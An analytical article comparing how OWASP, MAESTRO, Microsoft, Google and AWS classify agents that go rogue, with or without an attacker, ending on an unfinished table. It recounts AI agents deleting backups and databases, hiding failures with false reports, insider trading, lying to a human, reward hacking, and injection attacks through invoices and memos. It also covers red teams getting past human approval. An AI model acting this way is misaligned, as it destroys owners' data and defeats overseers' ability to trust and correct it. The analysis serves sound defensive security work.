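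These criteria describe what the model can do, regardless of who set the harmful aim. The agent that obeyed the hidden text in the invoice meets them if it keeps a lasting memory, even though it was carrying out the outsider's plan. So an "actor" in OWASP's sense may be only a tool in the attack. Invicti is right that OWASP uses the word, but OWASP doesn't use it to mean a threat actor.

Excessive Agency also fits poorly with the boundary between the two lists, because a model without tools can hardly have too much agency. The entry is on the list for components, yet most of its examples involve a model that already meets part of the test for an actor. According to Respan, OWASP accepts that many real incidents fall on the boundary and advises teams to read both lists. A team assessing the backup agent would therefore also consult the agentic list, which has an entry for rogue agents.

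## Does OWASP's rogue agent need an attacker?

OWASP's agentic list defines rogue agents as malicious or compromised, which suggests that somebody built or corrupted them to do harm. But its examples don't require an attacker. In one, an agent deletes a company's backups because that is the most effective way to cut cloud costs. Nobody attacked this agent, and it is almost exactly the cost-cutting agent in version (c) of the deletion.

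OWASP has two main documents on agents, both from December 2025. The threat guide, *Agentic AI*, describes seventeen threats, T1 to T17. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications lists risks ASI01 to ASI10 (ASI stands for Agentic Security Initiative). OWASP (2025) published the Top 10 on 9 December and had not replaced it a year later. The threat guide is at version 1.1, which OWASP called a minor update "synchronised with our Top 10". The two documents still conflict on some points, and the threat guide also contradicts itself.

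### Two definitions of T7

OWASP's threat guide gives two definitions of threat T7, Misaligned and Deceptive Behaviors. According to the summary table, it arises when agents "develop misaligned strategies without direct malicious input". OWASP adds that the behaviour comes from advanced reasoning, unlike hallucination or random error. This definition covers the cost-cutting agent but not the agent that misread a date.

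In the longer description a few pages later, T7 occurs "when attackers exploit prompt injection vulnerabilities or AI's tendency to bypass constraints". Read literally, this includes the AI's own tendency to bypass constraints only when an attacker exploits it. So the cost-cutting agent no longer qualifies, while the agent that obeyed the injected invoice might.

The writer may have meant "or when an AI bypasses constraints by itself" and lost a few words in editing. None of the five scenarios under the longer description mentions an attacker, which supports this guess.

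The guide's sample threat models are less consistent:

- For an office assistant that can read a user's email, the T7 example is an attack. Injected text makes the assistant send data to an outsider while it gives the user a perfectly normal summary.
- For a smart home, the T7 example has no attacker behind the agent's decision. The agent puts user convenience ahead of security and approves suspicious access requests to avoid complaints.
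- For an expenses system, OWASP describes the risk as an AI that alters its own logic to achieve a goal. In the example, though, an attacker exploits the system's targets for processing time to get fraudulent claims through.

The difference affects whether a team tests the backup agent with a tight savings target or only with hostile text. A team that follows the guide's recommended series of questions reaches the longer description, which includes an attacker.

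### Where the T7 scenarios came from

Each of the five T7 scenarios is one sentence long. Two look invented: a trading AI that breaks rules to meet its profit targets, and an agent that manipulates its own availability targets to avoid a shutdown. The other three can be traced to their origins, though one describes an event that never happened.

In OWASP's example, a military drone in a simulation treated an operator's abort command as an obstacle to its mission, with lethal results. The story comes from Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, who told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. In Hamilton's telling, the drone earned points for destroying missile sites and killed its operator because the operator sometimes withheld permission. After it was trained not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communications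 tower the operator was using.

Hamilton soon told the Society that he had misspoken. The simulation was a thought experiment, and the Air Force had never run it. He still considered the outcome plausible, and a drone that switched from attacking the operator to attacking the tower would be a very good example of threat shifting. But no such incident occurred, and OWASP's only caution is the word "reportedly", in a document published two and a half years after the correction.

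The CAPTCHA scenario did happen, although in a test, which OpenAI described in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, was testing the model before its release when GPT-4 asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 reasoned that it should hide what it was and make up an excuse, then replied that it had a vision impairment. A researcher helped to operate the website, so OWASP's phrase "hired a human" slightly overstates what the model did alone, but the model came up with the lie itself.

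The insider-trading scenario comes from a 2023 experiment at Apollo Research, a safety lab. Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn had GPT-4 trade shares for a simulated company under pressure to perform, then gave it a tip about an upcoming merger. The model had been told that management disapproved of insider trading. It traded on the tip anyway in roughly three-quarters of the runs, and usually told its manager that the trade was based on market analysis. OWASP doesn't mention that the scenario was simulated or that the model hid its reason for trading, which is the deceptive part.

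Only two of the five scenarios describe something an AI system did, and both are tests of GPT-4. They support the definition in the summary table, because no attacker told the model to deceive anyone in either test. But they are a weak basis for a threat category in December 2025, and OWASP had a better case, which it had put under a different threat.

### One incident in two categories

A coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database and concealed the failure. The threat guide lists this incident under T17, Supply Chain Compromise, which covers harmful components, such as a poisoned model or software library, that get into an agent and let an attacker manipulate it. The other scenario under T17 fits that definition well. An attacker planted a destructive prompt in the code repository of Amazon's coding assistant, and Amazon unknowingly released it to thousands of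 developers.

The Replit case doesn't fit T17. OWASP blames it on poor separation between test and production systems, tools that ran without a sandbox, and prompts that nobody validated. These are weaknesses in how people set up the system, and none involves a tampered component. An investigator who started from T17 would check packages and signatures and probably find nothing wrong.

OWASP's announcement of the Top 10 instead gives the "Replit meltdown" as its example of ASI10, Rogue Agents. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by the Top 10's co-lead, does the same. The accounts also differ on whether the agent hallucinated a fake database (the threat guide) or a maintenance task (Sotiropoulos).

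ASI10 is the better category for the episode, because OWASP's accounts all focus on what the agent did and how it hid the result. In the threat guide, OWASP attributes false test results to the agent and mentions no attacker, so T7 would have been the natural category there. OWASP may have hesitated to use it because it describes the episode as starting with a hallucination, and the T7 summary table excludes hallucinations. But elsewhere in the guide, OWASP accepts that misaligned behaviour and cascading hallucinations overlap.

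### T13 and the count of roles

The threat guide's own entry for rogue agents, T13, does need an attacker. It covers "malicious or compromised" agents in multi-agent systems. OWASP says adversaries introduce these agents deliberately or they arise from compromised components, so "malicious" refers to the adversary's purpose.

All four T13 scenarios match that explanation. In one, a rogue agent poses as the AI that approves payments and inserts fraudulent transactions. In another, it splits a fraudulent transaction among several agents with few privileges, so that no single approval triggers a manual check. In a third, a group of rogue agents floods a system with tasks. The last is an "infectious backdoor", in which one compromised agent puts malicious logic into its reasoning and other agents absorb it when they read its output.

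T13 also applies only to systems with more than one agent. The question that leads to it in the guide is whether the system relies on multiple interacting agents, and a company with a single backup agent would answer no. A company with several agents would read T13 but find nothing about a cost-cutting agent that gets another agent with more permissions to delete the backups when neither agent is malicious or compromised.

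The next table sorts all seventeen threats by the role the summary table gives the AI. Many attacks corrupt an agent and then use it, so a threat counts under "target" if its definition is mainly about attacking the agent or something it depends on, and under "tool" if it is mainly about what an attacker gets the agent to do.

| Role of the AI | Threats | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Memory Poisoning (T1), Privilege Compromise (T3), Resource Overload (T4), Cascading Hallucination Attacks (T5), Intent Breaking and Goal Manipulation (T6), Identity Spoofing (T9), Unexpected Code Attacks (T11), Agent Communication Poisoning (T12), Human Attacks on Multi-Agent Systems (T14), Inter-Agent Protocol Abuse (T16), Supply Chain Compromise (T17) | 11 |
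| Tool | Tool Misuse (T2), Overwhelming Human in the Loop (T10), Rogue Agents (T13), Human Manipulation (T15) | 4 |
| Actor | Misaligned and Deceptive Behaviors (T7) | 1 |
| No clear role | Repudiation and Untraceability (T8) | 1 |

Several of these are judgement calls. The attack in T10 targets the human reviewers, and the AI mostly supplies the flood of requests that wears them down. T2 and T6 overlap on agent hijacking. T8 covers missing records of what an agent did, which are a weakness whether or not anyone attacks.

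In the summary table, the AI is the target in T5, and the entry describes attacks that exploit an AI's tendency to produce false information. But OWASP also gives an example that is an accident, like the misread date. One agent mistakes a suspicious transaction for a legitimate one, and other agents act on the error.

In the introduction to the threats, OWASP uses wording relevant to T3 that makes the AI sound like an actor, writing that agentic AI "will exploit any misconfigurations or gaps in dynamic access". But the T3 definition and its three scenarios all involve an attacker, so T3 stays in the first row. Reclassifying the doubtful cases changes the balance between targets and tools, but even by a generous count, the AI is the actor in only two of the seventeen threats.

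### How ASI10 combines T7 and T13

ASI10's opening words come from T13, but much of its content comes from ideas closer to T7. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose writer sat on the Top 10's review board, quotes the definition as "malicious or compromised AI agents that deviate from their intended function or authorized scope". The definition also covers systems where agents work with people, so a company with only one agent can no longer skip this entry.

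*OWASP ASI10*, a summary of the entry by the security vendor PointGuard AI, explains that the risk is the loss of behavioural integrity once an agent has begun to diverge, not the intrusion that may have started the divergence. It says an attack such as prompt injection or supply-chain tampering "can initiate the drift". The word "can" allows for drift that begins without an attack.

The patterns that PointGuard AI lists include some that don't need an active attacker. Goal drift and scheming describe an agent that appears compliant while pursuing hidden objectives. Reward hacking means that an agent games its measure of success, as the cost-cutting agent does when it treats lowering the bill as its only goal. Other patterns include agents that take over trusted workflows or copy themselves. In one scenario, an agent continues to leak data after its operators have removed the poisoned source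 that first misled it. The attacker set that aim but may no longer be pursuing it.

This makes the timing rule useful for the injected invoice. The hidden text is a case of Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01), and the deletion is its result. If the agent keeps clearing storage every night after somebody removes the invoice, ASI10 describes the problem well.

The cost-cutting agent fits OWASP's examples of rogue agents but not its definition. Nobody compromised the agent, and "malicious" doesn't seem to fit one that is trying to lower a storage bill. Readers will either exclude it or treat it as the standard case, depending on whether they follow the definition or the examples.

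Unlike the definition of a rogue agent, three other entries in the Top 10 explicitly allow for harm without an attacker. As Resilient Cyber quotes the definitions, Tool Misuse and Exploitation (ASI02) covers an agent that stays within its privileges but uses a legitimate tool in an unsafe or unintended way, "for example deleting valuable data". Cascading Failures (ASI08) can begin with a hallucination, and Human-Agent Trust Exploitation (ASI09) can result from "misaligned designs" as well as adversaries.

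The ASI02 definition is also a substantive change from the threat guide, where Tool Misuse (T2) occurs when attackers manipulate an agent. ASI02 is worded broadly enough that a team could file both the cost-cutting agent and the misread date under it. The label wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because ASI02 describes how the agent used the tool but doesn't specify why.

### Published summaries disagree

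Given this text, people understandably summarise ASI10 in different ways. Sotiropoulos uses two versions in the same slides. The overview refers to "compromised or malicious agents", while the ASI10 slide describes an agent that becomes "misaligned or compromised" and lists behavioural drift among the causes. The overview is still labelled "Release Candidate", so its wording may be older, but the published definition also begins with "malicious or compromised".

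Other summaries follow one version or the other. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* repeats the overview wording, so its readers will expect an attacker. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* uses the phrase "compromised or misaligned agents". Fidelis Security says explicitly that the agent's drift may have started with a compromise or "emerged on its own".

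Zealynx goes further and argues that "rogue" means misaligned in production, not malicious. In its view, ASI10 covers agents that do what their incentives or surrounding software encouraged rather than what the operator wanted. That describes the cost-cutting agent well, but it is hard to reconcile with OWASP's definition, which begins with the word "malicious". *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) also leaves out the attacker and shortens the entry to "rogue agent misalignment".

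The disagreement also appears in research that uses the list. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) describes how to trace an incident back to where it entered an application. Its threat model assumes an adversary who uses indirect prompt injection or poisons the agent's memory, and it treats these two attacks as covering every OWASP category that targets an agent's own functions. It classes the remaining categories as either familiar software risks or risks outside the application, and puts "insider threats" in the second group. That term most likely refers to ASI10, since OWASP compares rogue agents to insiders.

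The tracing method depends on this assumption. It looks for the call to another program that returned the malicious data, and reports the call's name, file and line of code. This should work well for the injected invoice, where the hidden text came in through the program that fetched the document. But the cost-cutting agent's calls all returned accurate data: the size of the bill, the list of files and the price of storing them. With no malicious input to find, the method could at best report that the search had failed.

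*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures, takes nearly the opposite approach. It assigns ASI10 by behaviour, whenever an agent acts harmfully or deceptively outside its intended function or authorised scope. This includes "adversary-operated agent use", which would cover the outsider's separate AI in version (b) of the deletion. It is hard to see how that system had gone rogue, since it did exactly what its operator wanted.

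The Registry has OWASP codes for 451 incidents but not for another 36, which are mostly perception and planning failures in older kinds of AI. Its ASI10 total could therefore mix hijacked and misaligned agents, as OWASP's incident count for Excessive Agency can. It could also include obedient agents that work for criminals.

### The case for a broad category

Some of this is probably careless drafting. But a broad category is also practical, because defenders often can't tell at first why an agent is misbehaving.

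*Rogue agents*, a lesson from the software security company Snyk, uses an imaginary agent called Indexer to illustrate the problem. Indexer maintains a company's internal search index. It reads a poisoned document that looks like an ordinary memo about search quality. The memo recommends broader coverage and says that engagement is the best sign of a document's value. Indexer adopts this advice as a permanent part of its job. It starts indexing files outside its approved sources, and other agents come to rely on the larger index. Later, because hardly anyone opens security advisories, Indexer ranks them so low that staff can't find them.

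Investigators find no exploit, no malicious code and no breach of policy. Indexer had permission to read every file it read. A well-meaning colleague could have written the same memo, with the same result, so whether Indexer was compromised or simply drifted depends on what the memo's writer intended. Investigators can't tell that from the agent's logs.

Real attacks can be just as hard to recognise from the agent's behaviour. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* describes a backdoor in LiteLLM, a software package that connects many agent frameworks to language models. The compromised version was available for only three hours in March 2026, but people downloaded it nearly 47,000 times. A company that installed it might first notice an agent behaving oddly and find no suspicious prompt in the agent's history.

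In cases like these, a team that must establish the cause before choosing a category will lose time. Snyk recommends stopping the agent quickly and preserving its state, because otherwise an organisation can't distinguish drift from compromise. Neither step requires knowing whether there was an attacker. According to Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases AI Security Report to Empower Security Professionals with New Tools* (2026), OWASP now makes the more general argument that AI safety and AI security can't be separate disciplines once systems have autonomy and access to tools.

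However, "rogue" becomes too broad a category if it also covers software faults, because it then no longer separates an agent that chooses a harmful plan from a program that has broken. Snyk compares rogue agents to the 2012 failure at Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes after a faulty software release left old code running on one server. That fault involved no attacker, but the old code wasn't pursuing an aim either, and it wouldn't have tried another route if someone had blocked its trades.

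A related difficulty, which Microsoft raises in its discussion of the OWASP list, is that a system can be "working as designed" and still take steps that a person would be unlikely to approve, because its boundaries were unclear or its permissions too broad. The cost-cutting agent fits both descriptions, so an investigator could attribute the deletion to a rogue agent after looking at the agent's plan, or to bad system design after looking at the company's instructions.

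Help Net Security reports that prompt injection still causes most agent security failures in production. That is a good reason to look for an attacker first, but not to keep looking indefinitely. A team that reads ASI10 as requiring an attacker may never conclude that there was none.

The simplest remedy is to record the cause separately from the behaviour. The Registry's coding rules already allow part of this, because one incident can have several codes. If an agent went wrong after reading injected instructions, the incident can be coded ASI01 as well as ASI10. An incident coded only ASI10 could still involve either a misaligned agent or an attacker's own agent, so the record would also need a field for who set the harmful aim. Investigators could enter "unknown" in that field during the first hours.

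## How do cloud-security threat models classify an agent that departs from its purpose?

Most cloud-security threat models attribute an agent's departure from its purpose to an attack. Ken Huang designed MAESTRO, the Cloud Security Alliance's method, partly to cover agents with misaligned goals, but nearly all of its entries describe attacks. Microsoft treats misalignment as an effect of other failures. Google and AWS (Amazon's cloud business) more readily allow that an agent can go wrong by itself.

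### What older methods missed

*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025), published on the Alliance's blog, introduced MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome). Huang, who co-chairs the Alliance's AI safety working groups, first reviewed six established methods and found all of them useful but incomplete for agents.

Microsoft's STRIDE sorts threats into spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Huang objects that it doesn't cover attacks on machine learning, such as poisoned training data, and is poor at modelling agents that act autonomously or affect each other. PASTA, a seven-stage method, simulates attacks from the attacker's point of view. Huang values its focus on motive but suggests adding categories for the unintended consequences of autonomy. The other four methods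 are LINDDUN (privacy), OCTAVE (organisational risk), Trike (modelling which actions a system should allow) and VAST (fast-moving software development).

*Taking Maestro in Stride*, an article from the security firm Bishop Fox, argues more specifically that STRIDE struggles because a threat model has to treat an agent as a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor all at once. The agent can also be a trusted insider for one process and a potentially malicious outsider for another.

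Huang lists misaligned goals among the gaps in the older methods, and this seems to describe the cost-cutting agent in version (c) of the backup example. But Huang's illustration is a "corrupted" share-trading agent that maximises losses instead of gains, which sounds more like sabotage. An agent that broke the law to pursue gains would have been a better example, because nobody would need to tamper with it.

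Two other gaps also involve no attacker. Agents may secretly collude, for instance to manipulate market prices, or they may inadvertently cause harm by competing for resources. But the lists of threats that follow have no entry for either.

### Seven layers and fifty threats

MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers and gives a list of threats for each.

| Layer | What it contains | Threats listed | Examples |
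|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation Models | The underlying model | 6 | Model theft, hidden backdoors |
| 2. Data Operations | Databases and document stores | 6 | Poisoned or stolen data |
| 3. Agent Frameworks | Toolkits for building agents | 6 | Malicious libraries |
| 4. Deployment and Infrastructure | Servers and cloud services | 6 | Infected containers, hijacked computing power |
| 5. Evaluation and Observability | Testing and monitoring | 6 | Rigged benchmarks, falsified monitoring data |
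| 6. Security and Compliance | Controls across all layers, including AI agents that do security work | 7 | Disabled security systems, bias |
| 7. Agent Ecosystem | The marketplace where agents meet users and businesses | 13 | Impersonation, false reviews |

A team first breaks its system into these layers and writes down each agent's capabilities, goals and interactions. It then works through the threats in each layer, looks for threats that cross layers, scores each threat's likelihood and impact, and plans defences.

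Huang lists five cross-layer threats: supply chain attacks, lateral movement, privilege escalation, data leakage and "goal misalignment cascades". In one example, an attacker exploits a flaw in a container (layer 4) to reach a running agent. The attacker then plants false data in the agent's data store (layer 2), which corrupts the next update of the model (layer 1). If a separate team looked after each layer, each might see only a small problem and miss the wider attack.

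### Which entries need an attacker

About seven of the fifty layer entries can occur without an attacker, and most of those concern bias, misconfiguration or poor documentation. The entries closest to misalignment, deception or a compromised agent are these:

| Entry | Layer | Does it need an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised Agents | 7 | Yes, someone designed the agent to do harm |
| Agent Impersonation; Agent Identity Attack | 7 | Yes |
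| Agent Tool Misuse | 7 | Yes, someone manipulates the agent |
| Agent Goal Manipulation | 7 | Yes |
| Repudiation | 7 | No, agents deny their own actions |
| Compromised Security AI Agents | 6 | Yes |
| Evasion of Detection | 5 | Probably, the agent is "designed to avoid triggering alerts" |
| Framework Evasion | 3 | Probably, for the same reason |
| Privilege Escalation | Several | No, "an agent or attacker" may gain the privileges |
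| Goal Misalignment Cascades | Several | No, though the example given is data poisoning |

Layers 1 and 2 also list ways to corrupt a model or its data, all of them attacks.

The title "Compromised Agents" is misleading because the entry describes malicious agents that pose as legitimate services, not honest agents that someone has taken over. The two evasion entries are ambiguous because a model might learn in training to avoid alerts without anyone designing it to. Privilege Escalation is the only entry that lists the agent as an alternative to an attacker.

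Huang also gives an example threat for each of eight common agent designs, and every example involves an attacker. In the example for an agent working alone, the attacker changes the agent's goal from maximising some value to minimising it. Huang suggests validating inputs and restricting access to the agent's internal settings. Neither defence would have stopped the cost-cutting agent, because its savings target came from the company.

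### The cost-cutting agent, layer by layer

Here is how version (c), including the agent's false report, fares at each layer:

1. **Foundation Models.** The model chose the deletion. All six threats here are attacks on a model or attempts to steal it or its training data, so none applies.
2. **Data Operations.** The agent had accurate data about the bill and the files. Losing the backups resembles Data Tampering, but Huang defines that as altered data that makes an agent behave wrongly. Here the agent's behaviour destroyed the data.
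3. **Agent Frameworks.** The plan became a delete command at this layer. Framework Evasion covers agents that bypass security controls, and this agent didn't bypass any.
4. **Deployment and Infrastructure.** The storage service accepted a valid credential, and nobody had tampered with the servers.
5. **Evaluation and Observability.** A monitor could notice a sudden fall in the amount of stored data. This is the best chance of catching the deletion, although some backups would already be gone. The false report also resembles Evasion of Detection, if the team ignores the word "designed".
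6. **Security and Compliance.** The deletion might break a legal duty to keep records. But the compliance entry covers only AI agents that do security work.
7. **Agent Ecosystem.** Tool Misuse and Goal Manipulation look promising, but both require someone to manipulate the agent. Repudiation fits the false report.

Goal Misalignment Cascades would apply only if the agent's aim spread to other agents, for example if it passed the deletion to one that still had permission.

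MAESTRO therefore has an entry for the false report and a layer that might reveal the deletion, but no entry for the decision to delete. This is partly because it organises threats by component. The decision came from the combination of the model, the company's instruction and the available tools, each of which could pass inspection separately.

Huang's method comes closest to covering the agent's aim in its first step, where the team writes down the agent's goals, in this case "cut storage costs by a third". The later steps don't require the team to identify which ways of reaching that goal the company would reject. A team could easily add that question and record the answers with its cross-layer threats, so a method organised by component can accommodate an agent's aim.

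The recommended defences include runtime monitoring for unsafe behaviour and formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification. As in ATLAS, these defences address misalignment, but no listed threat matches them. Relying on formal verification also seems optimistic, because somebody would have to write "keep the current backups" into the specification, and the company failed to give its agent that instruction.

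### A playbook with "rogue LLM output" as a threat actor

An openly licensed MAESTRO playbook on GitHub fills part of this gap by combining Huang's layers with OWASP's threats. The T7 entry in MAESTRO's *Threat Taxonomy* covers any agent that deviates from intended behaviour or policies, with or without an attacker. The playbook's checklists also include model alignment at layer 1, runaway agents at layer 3 and drift detection at layer 5. A team that follows them has a reasonable chance of anticipating the cost-cutting agent.

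The third of the playbook's ten phases covers who might threaten the system. MAESTRO lists five categories of threat actor: external attackers, malicious insiders, nation states, automated threats and compromised agents. Compromised agents are those that someone has subverted, for instance by prompt injection, and the playbook describes one with high autonomy as "effectively a threat actor itself". In the backup example, the agent that read the invoice would belong in this category, because its harmful aim came from the outsider.

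MAESTRO's *Worked Example* goes further and lists "Rogue LLM output" as a threat actor in an imaginary system where three agents review code, set up cloud infrastructure and deploy software. The table of threat actors gives it low to moderate capability and the motivation "Not intentional", which makes it an odd kind of actor because it has no aim.

In one incident of this type in the example, the infrastructure agent hallucinates a network rule that opens an unusual port. The rule goes live as part of an approved plan and stays in place for weeks until an attacker finds it. This is more like the misread date than the cost-cutting agent, since the agent wasn't trying to open the port. A second MAESTRO example, for an agent that customers use through a chat window, lists customers, employees, competitors, a bot and a vendor as threat actors, but not the AI. So the playbook leaves it unclear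 whether a faulty model counts as a threat actor.

### MAESTRO in a development pipeline

*Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) describes TITO, an open-source scanner that looks for agent threats in source code. TITO began as a general threat modelling tool, and Leath and Huang added MAESTRO's layers because it missed the risks specific to agents. When teams used it, Leath and Huang found that the main problem was threat models going out of date as developers added tools, plugins and prompts. TITO can therefore check every pull request (a proposed code change), list only the threats that the change introduces, and block the change if any is serious enough.

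The TITO demonstration uses an assistant that can run shell commands, read and write files, browse the web, query a database and send notifications. In about three seconds, TITO found 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats. The most serious threat was an exposed access key, which ordinary scanners also find. The more useful result was a path from the user's message through the model to the tools, with no permission check. An injected instruction could use that path to run commands and send data out, and could stay in the agent's memory.

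Leath and Huang report critical findings for every agent with tools across dozens of codebases. They attribute this to the way people build agents. It could also mean that TITO's threshold for "critical" is too low to separate dangerous agents from ordinary ones. Leath and Huang don't give false-alarm rates, so it is hard to tell.

TITO would probably flag a missing check between the backup agent's model and its delete command, and adding that check could have saved the backups. But the danger came from the company's instruction, which could be given without a pull request. If a developer did put the savings target in a stored prompt, the scan would look for injection risk and effects on tools, but Leath and Huang don't describe a test of what the agent would do to reach the target. TITO also covers only layers 1 to 3, not the monitoring layer, where the deletion is most likely to show up.

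### A test on a network-monitoring agent

Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, applied MAESTRO to an agent they had built to watch network traffic, explain anomalies and adjust its own settings. They scored ten threats with the formula

R = P × I × E

where P is likelihood, I is impact and E is exploitability. Each is 1 (low), 2 (medium) or 3 (high), so the highest possible risk score is 27. Resource exhaustion scored 27, three threats scored 18 and four scored 12. Goal manipulation and knowledge base poisoning came last with 9.

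The formula underrates threats that have no attacker. Exploitability measures how easily an adversary could carry out or guide the threat, so a threat without an adversary would presumably get the minimum of 1. Its total could then never exceed 9, however likely and damaging it was. If the cost-cutting agent were very likely to delete the backups and the loss would be severe, the threat would score 3 × 3 × 1 = 9. Zambare and colleagues call a score of 9 high priority in one illustration, but it would still tie for last place in their ranking. NIST's older scheme avoids this problem because it leaves an adversary's abilities out of the assessment when the source is a failure or an accident.

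The researchers then tried two attacks. In the first, they replayed recorded denial-of-service traffic at 10,000 packets per second. The agent's dashboard normally updated every seven or eight seconds, and the delay grew to more than 13 seconds. (One passage puts the increase at about thirteenfold, which doesn't match these readings.)

In the second, they added 20 fake high-severity attacks to the agent's history file. The agent took this as evidence of a dangerous environment and recorded traffic for much longer than usual. The resulting files were so large that they slowed its analysis and used up memory. This supports Huang's point about cross-layer threats, because poisoned data at one layer led to exhausted resources at another.

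The results show that the two threats are real for this agent and that a team can use MAESTRO to find them, but not that MAESTRO works better than STRIDE. The researchers didn't run both on the same system, and a flood of traffic would slow most monitoring software. They also didn't give the agent a difficult goal in either test to see how it would pursue it. That would have been worth trying, since their own example of goal manipulation is an agent that drifts into favouring performance over security.

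The study also shows how hard it is to assign threats to layers. Four of the ten threats have different main layers in the first mapping and the risk table. Supply chain compromise, for example, moves from layer 6 to layer 2. An agent's aim, which depends on several components, would be at least as hard to place.

### Microsoft treats misalignment as an effect

Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) divides failures into security failures and safety failures, and defines both without requiring an attacker. A security failure is a loss of confidentiality, availability or integrity in the agent system. A safety failure affects the responsible use of AI and often harms users or society, for example by giving some users worse service than others.

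*Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, a whitepaper by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, lists 16 security failures, including agent compromise and memory poisoning, and 11 safety failures, including hallucination and misinterpretation of instructions. Misalignment appears among the effects these failures can have, rather than on either list, and is described as an agent pursuing "an intent and purpose not desired by the user or creator". According to the whitepaper, it can arise "benignly", through problems in data or models, or deliberately, through an attack.

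This has the advantage of separating how an agent behaves from why. Bryan and colleagues also distinguish misalignment from "agent action abuse", where the agent keeps its original intent and a threat actor adds another. This is close to classifying cases by who set the harmful aim.

The disadvantage is that a team looking for the cause of the deletion must choose from the list of failures. Misinterpretation of instructions would make it a safety matter, and excessive agency would make it a security matter. Both are defensible, and the choice could decide which department investigates. (Whether the two should be separate at all is a wider argument.)

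Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) presents version 2.0, which adds seven failure modes:

- malicious components in an agent's supply chain
- goal hijacking
- agents that claim false identities or permissions to other agents
- visual attacks on agents that operate a screen
- misleading data planted early in a session
- abuse of plugins and of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools
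- disclosure of how the system works

The first six are attacks, and the last helps attackers. Even goal hijacking depends on "adversarial instructions", so it covers the injected invoice but not the cost-cutting agent.

Version 2.0 may have added no misalignment categories because of how Microsoft gathered its evidence. Microsoft drew on a year of red teaming, in which staff attack a system to find its weaknesses. Red teaming, which MITRE also recommends, is a good way to find out how attackers succeed, but it is unlikely to reveal an agent that goes wrong by itself. The absence of new categories is therefore weak evidence about how often misalignment happens.

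Some of the new advice would still help. The red team got around human approval more consistently than any other safeguard, for instance by tiring reviewers with requests or splitting a harmful action into harmless-looking steps. Microsoft now recommends that approval requests describe the actual tool calls instead of relying on the agent's description of what it is doing. A request written that way would have exposed the cost-cutting agent's deletion.

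### Google classifies the action

Google's guidance on agents is part of its Secure AI Framework (SAIF). In *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025) name rogue actions and the disclosure of sensitive data as two key risks. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment*, an online questionnaire, defines a rogue action as an operation "not aligned with the user's intent". It says rogue actions can happen accidentally, so an action can fall into this category without an attacker being involved.

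Google's definition covers three of the four versions of the deletion, because the company didn't want its agent to obey the invoice, misread the date or delete current backups to save money. It excludes the outsider's separate AI, which did what its user wanted. This separates the cases more clearly than OWASP's "rogue agent" does. Applying "rogue" to an action rather than an agent also helps, because a team can record what happened without first deciding whether the agent was malicious, compromised or confused.

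But the category includes both the cost-cutting agent and the one that misread a date, and only the first is likely to look for another way to reach its goal if someone blocks it. The user's intent can also be hard to determine. The company did want a lower bill, and it didn't mention the backups in its instruction.

The questionnaire is narrower than the definition on testing. Its question about guardrails covers "accidental or malicious misuse", but its question about testing covers only prompt injection. A company could truthfully answer yes without having tested its agent with a tight savings target.

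Google's *Focus on Agents* extends SAIF's risk map to the parts of an agent, starting with the part that takes in instructions and surrounding data. Like Huang, Google classifies risks by component, but it also includes a risk defined by what the agent does, so the deletion can be classified even if no component is faulty.

### AWS sorts agents by their freedom

AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* classifies an agent before anything goes wrong. It distinguishes agency, which is what the agent is allowed to do, from autonomy, which is how much it can do without human involvement. An agent with many tools has high agency, but its autonomy is low if someone must approve every action.

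AWS defines four scopes and illustrates them with a calendar assistant:

- **Scope 1, no agency:** The assistant finds free times, and a person books the meeting.
- **Scope 2, prescribed agency:** It proposes a time and sends the invitation once the user approves.
- **Scope 3, supervised agency:** The user asks for a meeting, and the assistant books it without further approval.
- **Scope 4, full agency:** It sees in the notes of one meeting that people agreed to another, and books it without a request.

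For each scope, AWS recommends controls in six areas: identity, memory and data, logging, controls on the agent and its model, limits on its actions, and coordination of its tools.

The cost-cutting agent belongs in scope 3, because a person set the task and the agent carried it out without approval. In scope 2, a person would have had to approve the deletion. For scope 3 agents, AWS recommends regular checks that the agent remains aligned with its original objectives, and automatic shut-offs for runaway processes. In its guidance for the public sector, AWS also expects a scope 3 agent to refer decisions beyond its authority to a person, but an agent that hides what it has done is unlikely to do so.

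The AWS matrix comes closer than any of the other schemes to treating the AI as an actor. It doesn't list threats one by one, so AWS never has to decide whether an agent's misbehaviour requires an attacker. AWS attributes unauthorised actions both to agents that "misinterpret objectives" and to compromised instructions. It wants to prevent agents from bypassing human authorisation in scope 2, and from disabling human oversight or expanding their capabilities without permission in scope 4. AWS lists adversaries who manipulate the channels for human intervention as a separate concern, which suggests that it doesn't assume an attacker is behind the agent.

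AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* page recommends logs that capture "not just what agents do, but why they make specific decisions". Such a log might have shown that the agent chose the backups because they were the largest item on the bill, although an agent that gave a false report might also give false reasons. AWS also advises companies to put fixed controls outside the agent, where manipulating the model can't get around them. A storage rule that protects recent backups is one such control.

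The table compares the main role that each scheme gives the AI with its treatment of the cost-cutting agent.

| Scheme | Sorts by | Main role of the AI | Where the cost-cutting agent fits |
|---|---|---|---|
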